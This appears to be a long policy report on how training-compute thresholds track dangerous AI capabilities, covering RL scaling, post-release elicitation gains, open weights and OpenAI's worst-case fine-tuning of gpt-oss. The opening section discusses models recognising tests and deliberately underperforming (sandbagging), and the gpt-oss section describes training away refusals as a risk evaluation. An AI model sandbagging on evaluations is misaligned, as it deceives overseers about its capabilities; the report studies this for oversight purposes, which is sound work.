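A model that knows it is being tested might perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic has measured how often its models mention that a situation looks like a test. Haiku 4.5 showed this awareness in about 9 percent of test scenarios, even after Anthropic removed those most likely to give the test away. In one evaluation, Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9 percent of transcripts, compared with roughly 1 percent for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. It was mostly reacting to inconsistencies in simulated tool results.

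These rates come from tests of behaviour, such as whether a model takes destructive actions under pressure. They don't show how often models recognise dangerous-capability tests, and a model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4 found no sign that the model pretended to be less capable than it was. The rates also count only cases where a model says it recognises the test, so the true figure could be higher.

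If a model did sandbag, the effect on a rule-out would depend on whether it failed at random or consistently. If it deliberately failed in a random 9 percent of cases, a test's sensitivity would fall from 80 to 72.8 percent. In the example, the chance that the model has the capability despite the rule-out would rise from 10.7 to 14.0 percent. Such occasional failures would hardly matter when testers count a task as solved if any of 10 or 30 attempts succeeds. But a model that recognised biological tests and always failed them would reduce the sensitivity to zero, however many attempts the testers made, and a rule-out would leave the chance unchanged at 37.5 percent.

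Sandbagging is harder to sustain when testers fine-tune a model on the task, and easier to spot when the model scores highly on related tests. A model that beats virologists at troubleshooting but fails an easier biology question would look suspicious. The risk of sandbagging is greater where ability is hard to predict from other results, as with the open-ended research judgement that now decides the CB-2 rule-outs.

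### Results that nobody publishes

Readers see only the results that developers choose to release. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), for example, lists no trial for six developers, and a reader can't tell whether each of them ran none or ran one and kept it private.

Publishing only selected test results can remove nearly all the value of a rule-out. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each with 50 percent sensitivity, on the model in the earlier example. If it publishes all five results and the model failed every test, the chance that the model has the capability falls from 37.5 to 1.8 percent. Suppose it instead publishes one failure and keeps the other results private. Readers could not tell this from an honest report of a single test, but the chance falls only to 36.8 percent, because a model with the capability would fail at least one of the five tests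 97 percent of the time.

There is no evidence that the developers discussed here select results this way, and their system cards include many results that count against a rule-out. Outside checks would let readers confirm this, but coverage is uneven. Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess its autonomy, but disclosed no equivalent check of its judgement on biology, in which it was less confident than before. The LessWrong review suggests that an assessor could at least examine all the private data behind the decision and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio has done for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

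## How does reinforcement learning after pre-training change the compute figure?

Rule-outs and positive findings both link a capability to the training compute of the tested model. Until late 2024, nearly all of that compute was used for pre-training. Developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, in some models to about as much as for pre-training, and a FLOP of reinforcement learning doesn't add the same ability as a FLOP of pre-training.

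### Learning from attempts

In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text and training corrects the prediction immediately, so the model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempt at a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had a model make 16 attempts at each maths problem and scored each attempt against the average of the 16, so a success counted for more on a problem the model usually failed.

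In reinforcement learning, a long attempt may yield only a verdict of right or wrong. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and learning from the result takes about six, so one attempt uses 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and yields at most one bit of information. With the same compute, the model could pre-train on about 13,000 tokens of text. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Reinforcement learning also needs a pre-trained model to start from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an untrained language model would hardly ever produce a right answer to learn from.

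According to Epoch AI, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024. Developers then found the methods behind reasoning models, which let them improve models' abilities by using much more post-training compute. Because post-training compute started so low, the first increases added little to the total. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and in Ord's illustration that raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute.

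The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 hours of H800 chip time, or 3.75 percent of the model's pre-training compute. The percentage seems to be a share of chip time, and the share of FLOP could be quite different. At the utilisation rates Epoch AI assumes for the two stages, reinforcement learning would have used about 2 to 7 × 10²² FLOP, which could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent of the pre-training FLOP.

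### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in February and August 2025, are the nearest thing to a natural experiment comparing pre-training and post-training compute. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, and more of it went to post-training. The two estimates for GPT-4.5 are 6.4 × 10²⁵ and about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 (interval 131.4 to 139.3).

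Epoch AI explains the reversal with a rough estimate of how much reasoning methods save. It supposes that GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, $2 million of post-training would give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and the compute-equivalent gain would be about 10, or one unit of p in the relation between compute and capability.

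Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving comes from limited data and that the saving depends on the benchmark. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 suggests there is a saving but doesn't show how large it is, because nobody outside OpenAI knows GPT-5's compute and OpenAI had almost six more months to improve its algorithms and data before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gives a slightly firmer comparison. It scored 139.6 on the index, about the same as GPT-4.5, with roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less, at least twelve times less than the central estimates for GPT-4.5. However, it also came out in August 2025, so its advantage includes gains from the same months of other progress.

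The compute saving probably also differs between dangerous capabilities. A program can check whether an exploit works or whether code passes its tests, which makes cyber-attack and software tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. Checking a laboratory protocol takes longer. A regulator who applied the tenfold saving to biology might therefore overstate how far post-training has lowered the compute needed.

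Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and chips for experiments, since running a larger model through practice problems takes more compute and rivals were ahead in coding. OpenAI also lacked enough good practice material. These obstacles are temporary, so the reversal may not last. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, but a cap on the final training run wouldn't count the experiments.

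### Grok 4 and the models that led with less

GPT-5 was not an isolated case, since most leading models after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI counts o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among them, although the top of its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly five times GPT-4's figure. The models with the most compute were often not the best. Epoch gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it says exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. But Epoch also lists Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is only 2.5 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

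Grok 4 is a better example of a large training run that did not produce a similarly large lead. It scored 147.4 on the index (interval 144.6 to 150.0) and o3 scored 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9), although Grok 4 probably used at least eight times as much training compute.

xAI spent heavily on both stages. A chart at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had taken as much compute as pre-training, according to Ord. This makes its total harder to pin down. Transformer reports estimates near both 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch's figure is about 5 × 10²⁶. Suppose that pre-training Grok 4 took as much compute as Epoch estimates for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10²⁶. An equal amount of reinforcement learning in FLOP would bring the total to 9.2 × 10²⁶. If the chart showed equal chip time instead, the reinforcement learning could have been as little as a seventh of the pre-training FLOP,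 because the chips are idle more often, and the total would be about 5.3 × 10²⁶. The same chart is therefore consistent with Epoch's figure and with one nearly twice as high.

Grok 4 had the largest known total training compute of its time, and possibly the most reinforcement learning compute, but this did not give it a clear lead. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, described below, show how weaker methods could have held it back.

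### One model, three totals

The table takes an invented model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training, about the same as GPT-4, and adds reinforcement learning worth 10, 100 or 200 percent of that amount. It compares the totals with three thresholds: the EU's, the one in the revoked 2023 US executive order, and one from a draft treaty. The treaty, proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

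| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training | Total training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimate | Above 10²⁴ (draft treaty) | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (US order, revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100% | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200% | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 | Yes | Yes | No |

The model's legal position is the same in every row. Pre-training alone puts it above the EU's threshold, and reinforcement learning would have to equal 400 percent of pre-training compute before the total reached 10²⁶. Because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, a model can stay between them even when its post-training compute changes a lot.

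With a smaller pre-training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reinforcement learning can push the total past the EU threshold. The total is 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP if reinforcement learning uses 10 percent as much compute as pre-training and 1.6 × 10²⁵ if it uses 100 percent, and it reaches the threshold at 25 percent. Under a rule that counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, the model would stay below the threshold however long its post-training lasted.

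### How much ability does more reinforcement learning buy?

The value of the 200 percent row depends on how well reinforcement learning scales, which researchers disagree about. Ord's critique starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. It shows scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against the compute used to run the model. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold increase. Running the model with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. Reinforcement learning gave about half the gain for the same increase in compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more running compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. This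 is roughly consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent.

To compare this with pre-training, Ord uses estimates that a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in running compute. Achieving that effect with reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase in its compute, as would a jump the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If these relationships hold throughout, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by some factor has the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by the cube root of that factor.

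The 200 percent row has 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the 10 percent row, which on Ord's figures is worth 2.7 times as much pre-training. The total also rises by a factor of 2.7, so total training compute would track ability rather well in this range, but not at either end. Going from 1 to 10 percent raises the total by only 9 percent but is worth about as much as doubling pre-training. Going from 200 to 2,000 percent multiplies the total by seven for the same benefit.

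A month earlier, Epoch AI had claimed a much larger benefit from post-training, saying that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If that held up to the 200 percent row, the extra reinforcement learning would be as useful as 20 times more pre-training, and a cap on total compute would miss most of the gain.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a direct reply to Ord, agrees that running a model for longer is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks it can already do. It regards the 10,000-fold figure as shaky because Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and developers have probably improved their methods since. Comparing slopes on one benchmark leaves out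 tasks that models could not do at any running budget until they had more reinforcement learning.

The best public evidence on methods comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/X)ᴮ)

Here X is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score before it. A is the score's ceiling, M is the compute at which the model reaches half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 91 percent of the possible gain at ten times M and 99 percent at a hundred times M. Beyond that, more compute raises the score very little.

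The ceiling depends on the training method. Correcting a small numerical mismatch between the chips that generated the answers and the chips that updated the model raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer can't make up for such a flaw with more compute, which may partly explain what happened with Grok 4. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

Epoch AI cites these experiments because the improved recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI's slope also doubled after o3, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would help as much as a tenfold increase in running compute, and the 20-fold increase in the example would be equivalent to about seven times more pre-training. The experiments were much smaller than o1 or o3, though, so the doubling may not apply to OpenAI's models.

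Shen and colleagues studied pre-training and reinforcement learning together, using chess because the value of every move can be checked. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then gave them reinforcement learning on puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. Models that had predicted human games better were better at puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from about 20 percent of the total for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter one. The 28 percent share equals 39 percent of pre-training compute, which falls between the first two rows of the table.

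The chess experiments used at most 10²¹ FLOP, at least ten thousand times less than frontier models use, and the only language test used a 1-billion-parameter model doing maths. The exact share is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic should do. The dependence on pre-training is more likely to carry over to frontier models, because Khatri and colleagues also found that bigger models gain more from reinforcement learning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size grows as a power of training compute, which also suggests that developers will want larger models as they do more reinforcement learning.

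### Has pre-training started growing again?

Reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its 2025 pace. At ten times every four months, which Epoch AI cites as one estimate, a stage that used 1 percent of pre-training compute in September 2024 would have matched pre-training by May 2025 and reached ten times that amount by September. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still using slightly less compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Once the two are equal, further growth in reinforcement learning has a large effect on total training compute, because another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

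Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs at that point, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. In Transformer, Josh You of Epoch attributed the pause partly to a shortage of chips. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips for months, and OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work. He didn't expect a new run of that size until 2027.

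The evidence from 2026 doesn't show whether the return has happened. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who analyse the chip industry, wrote in January that the companies were still concentrating on scaling compute for reinforcement learning while making pre-training more efficient. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training the base. If this second-hand claim is right, Composer 1.5 would be a real model past the 100 percent row. Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, but this is only weak evidence that pre-training hasn't grown, because developers have published so little about the models of 2026.

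### A separate limit on post-training

A cap could apply to total training compute, to post-training compute, or to both. To use hypothetical numbers, one rule could forbid more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and another could forbid more than 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training.

| Model | Pre-training (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Total cap of 10²⁶ | Post-training cap of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
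| Large base, little post-training | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The example above at 200% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Grok 4, if it split 5 × 10²⁶ equally | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first row resembles GPT-4.5, and the second is closer to the models that overtook it. A cap of 10²⁶ on total compute alone would have banned something like GPT-4.5 and probably allowed GPT-5, which OpenAI flagged for biological risk. A cap on post-training compute alone would allow a developer to build an enormous base model, which someone could improve later or in another country.

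A separate limit on post-training compute matters most for base models that already exist. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to keep current AI in use while stopping larger training runs. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be too large to train again, but its weights are public. If the authority counted only new computation, a developer could, with approval, legally add up to 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning to such a model, at least 14 times what DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took. If the authority also counted the base model's compute, even trivial fine-tuning of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, including when a hospital adapts one to its own records. A post-training limit well below the total cap would avoid both outcomes.

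A limit on reinforcement learning would be harder to enforce than a cap on pre-training. Monitoring under the draft treaty starts with finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and reinforcement learning involves both. In the set-up that Khatri and colleagues used, one group of chips only generates answers, while another updates the model and sends back the new parameters. An inspector who saw only the first group might mistake it for a service answering customers, unless they could also see the new parameters arriving.

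The amounts of compute are also small. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100-equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. An H800 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 16 such chips could supply DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 100,000 H800-hours in about 260 days, if they had enough memory to train the model.

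## How much can a released model improve without being retrained?

A model's training compute is fixed at release, but its abilities can keep growing. Users can connect it to a browser or a programming environment, write better prompts or let it work for longer, and anyone who has its weights can fine-tune it. These changes raise p or e in the relation between compute and capability and usually leave log C almost unchanged. A model that evaluators correctly judged to be below the capability threshold in 2024 may therefore cross it in 2025.

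### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements by converting each into a compute-equivalent gain. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to match the higher score.
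4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5, for example, adds about 0.7 to p or e.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with the improvement beat a larger one without it, which mostly gives lower bounds on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, though it took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to more than 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer hardly improved on translation, even though it could call a translation system.

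These are some of their estimates, all for models from 2020 to 2023:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: calculator, search engine and others | Over 20 on facts and maths | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools: web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting: a few solved examples | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
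| Prompting: reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding: a program that explores and revises solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
| Selection: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |

The gains can't simply be multiplied together. Multiplying three of the gains in the table (20, 26 and 26) gives about 13,500, which would make GPT-3 equivalent to a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several improvements help with the same task, but they had too little data to measure the effect.

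Several of the estimates are probably too high even on their own. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does well. The figure for step-by-step reasoning depends on a large Google model that had trained on too little text for its size, and the gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues used newer models. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps with a task. Many cyber and autonomy tests require running code, which no amount of pre-training lets a model do without a terminal, so C′ doesn't exist for them.

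Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so a 2026 model's test scores already include much of the improvement listed in the table. The 2023 figures are evidence that an inexpensive technique can improve a model as much as using 5 or 20 times the training compute would. They are weaker evidence of how much today's models can still improve.

### Re-dating a capability

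The invented models Alder and Birch reach a capability whose threshold with January 2023 methods, θ, is 27.0. A third invented model, Cedar, comes out in January 2024, the same month as Alder, with the same algorithms and post-training but only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Evaluators test Cedar and rule the capability out. A year later, new scaffolding and a larger running budget give Cedar a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

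| | Cedar, tested January 2024 | Cedar, retested January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, log C | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Algorithmic progress, a | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Post-training, p | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Elicitation, e | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 26.5 | 27.2 |

The sum now exceeds θ by 0.2, so Cedar has the capability, and so would a model trained in January 2024 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator who had seen Alder pass at 10²⁶ FLOP and Cedar fail at 3 × 10²⁵ might have capped training compute at Cedar's level. Even if every developer had complied, some models trained under the cap would have had the capability by 2025.

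The 2025 result comes from a model trained with 2024 methods. A researcher who recorded it as a 2025 data point would conclude that developers in 2025 need up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer with Birch's algorithms and post-training, plus Cedar's new tools, would need 3 × 10²⁴, a tenth as much. A dataset for setting a cap should therefore record both the training date and the test date for each result.

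A regulator can allow for later gains by dividing the compute at which a capability appears by the expected gain. If a capability appears at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's tools, and new tools will improve the model as much as 5 times more training compute would while it is in use, the cap has to be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar "safety buffer" for developers, who would add protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts.

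### ChatGPT agent and Deep Think

Two of the models that triggered biological safeguards in 2025 look like real versions of Cedar, but neither case shows the effect of tools or running time alone.

ChatGPT agent adds a browser and a terminal to a model from the o3 family. If OpenAI had only connected o3 to these tools, we would attribute the biological capability the company flagged in ChatGPT agent to o3's training compute and date it to o3's release in April. But OpenAI describes ChatGPT agent as a new model and hasn't published how much further training it received.

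Browsing also makes the gain harder to measure, because a model can find a test's answers online. Biological uplift is measured against a person who already has internet access, so an answer the model looks up may add little.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses parallel reasoning, scored 34.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, against 21.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had also trained Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques and a collection of high-quality maths solutions, so some of the improvement came from training, but the published scores don't show how much.

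### What a larger running budget adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced cleaner evidence by testing the same models with different token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the best models, the horizon at 80 percent success rose from about 2 hours to 14.

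Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had found with the smaller budget. So an evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have dated a 14-hour horizon about a year too late and matched it to a later model's training compute.

A fixed token budget limits models most on the longest tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI's figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. No model it tested finished The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have missed a capability that some of the models had.

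The extra running time is cheap for an attacker. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The gain from a larger token budget varies a lot between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 30 million tokens on five benchmarks outside cyber-security. They let the models summarise earlier work when it no longer fitted in memory, and submit many answers. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that evaluators typically use.

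| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, tasks in a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

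Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators had already given models large budgets. HealthBench is different, since its scores barely moved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. On AISI's hacking puzzles, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a model can search, check its work and try again. Exploits are much quicker to check than laboratory protocols, so a larger token budget probably moves cyber thresholds more than biological ones. But none of the seven benchmarks tests biological misuse, and HealthBench is only a loose substitute.

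Other results show that the gain varies widely between models, so a regulator can't apply one compute-equivalent gain for running time to all of them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger budget gave one unnamed model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but that on a test of defensive work the runs that spent the most did not reliably do best. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised GPT-5.4's score on general tasks from 57.8 to 60.2 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.3 to 55.9 percent.

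### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning to stop the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, from refusing requests. They then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with access to a terminal. OpenAI did not release either version.

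The imagined attacker had technical skill, good training software and a compute budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. At $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours on an H100 chip, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. That is far more than the one percent or less that Davidson and colleagues found typical for improving a trained model in 2023.

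OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its own o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

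The cyber version hardly improved. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which the original training was already meant to fix. Repeated attempts helped only when there were many of them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level puzzles. That many tries might be practical for an attacker searching public code but would be easy to notice on a live network.

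OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the fine-tuned models below High capability in both biology and cyber. This is one of the most useful negative results for estimating compute, because the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities and OpenAI disclosed the chip time, which converts to between 2.6 × 10²⁴ and about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. High capability therefore seems to take more than about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with OpenAI's mid-2025 methods.

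The bound is firmer for cyber than for biology. OpenAI judged the version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology mainly against o3, but in the same month it flagged GPT-5's reasoning model, which SecureBio had found broadly similar to o3. Under the more cautious standard applied to GPT-5, the fine-tuned gpt-oss might have been flagged too.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also list reasons why they might have missed some ability, including small training sets and simple scaffolds. Extra compute at run time added little, but they used it mainly to have the model answer many times and choose among the answers. AISI's large gains came mostly from single long runs, so Wallace and colleagues may not have tested the kind of extra compute that helps most.

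*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release and consider the range of modified versions that others might produce.

### Do the gains level off?

Davidson and colleagues thought that some techniques for improving a released model might give only one-time gains. For example, once a model answers a question many times and submits the most common answer, there may be no much better way of choosing among its answers. They expected tools, fine-tuning data and agent programs to keep improving. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict future compute-equivalent gains, but called their work incomplete and partly guesswork.

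Reinforcement learning before release may already provide much of the improvement that outsiders could once add. One commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that the gap between what models can do and what users get out of them had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The gpt-oss cyber result fits this guess, because OpenAI's fine-tuning added little to a model that had already been trained on similar skills. The commenter thought that more ability might remain hidden on messy tasks whose results are hard to check.

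Newer models generally gain more than older ones from running longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among ten attempts helps newer models less than older ones, but newer models generally reach higher scores when a single attempt has a large budget. The two oldest models they tested on FrontierMath stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. AISI found that the trend in cyber horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

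Cost slows these gains but does not stop them. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Another twentyfold increase, from 50 million tokens to 1 billion, would raise the average cost of a run from $10 to perhaps $200. Prices per token are falling, so an ability that is too expensive to use when a model is released may be affordable two years later.

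### Open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it when someone discovers a new technique. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer who watches for dangerous improvements might need a smaller safety buffer.

A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards and build on its abilities without oversight. Users can also apply any technique discovered later to copies they have already downloaded, so the highest sum an open model can reach can only rise. If Cedar's developer had also released a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, that model would cross the threshold once later gains reached a factor of 10, even if that took five years.

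An old open model normally matters less each year because attackers can switch to newer ones. But if an agreement capped training compute, the open models released before it might remain among the strongest available, and people would have more reason to improve them.

Developers can try to make weights harder to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that filtering text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as adding safeguards after pre-training did. OpenAI saw less benefit from a weaker measure, roughly halving several biology datasets for gpt-oss. The model still did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. Filtering also wouldn't prevent cyber misuse unless developers removed much of the programming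 knowledge that makes a model useful.

There is still no rigorous way to estimate the worst an altered model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A regulator would therefore have to guess the total gain. In the Cedar example, the capability appears at 10²⁶ FLOP with the tools of January 2024. If the regulator expected a gain of a factor of 5 while a closed model was on sale, the cap would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it expected a factor of 10 over the unlimited life of an open model, the cap would be 10²⁵ FLOP.

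## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress, which in practice includes better data, as the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. If a capability needs C₀ FLOP today and the yearly factor is r, then after t years it needs

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

In the relation between compute and capability, the term a grows by log r each year. Published estimates of r run from about 3 to about 60. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, they imply:

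| Yearly factor, r | Yearly rise in a | Needed after one year (FLOP) | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 |
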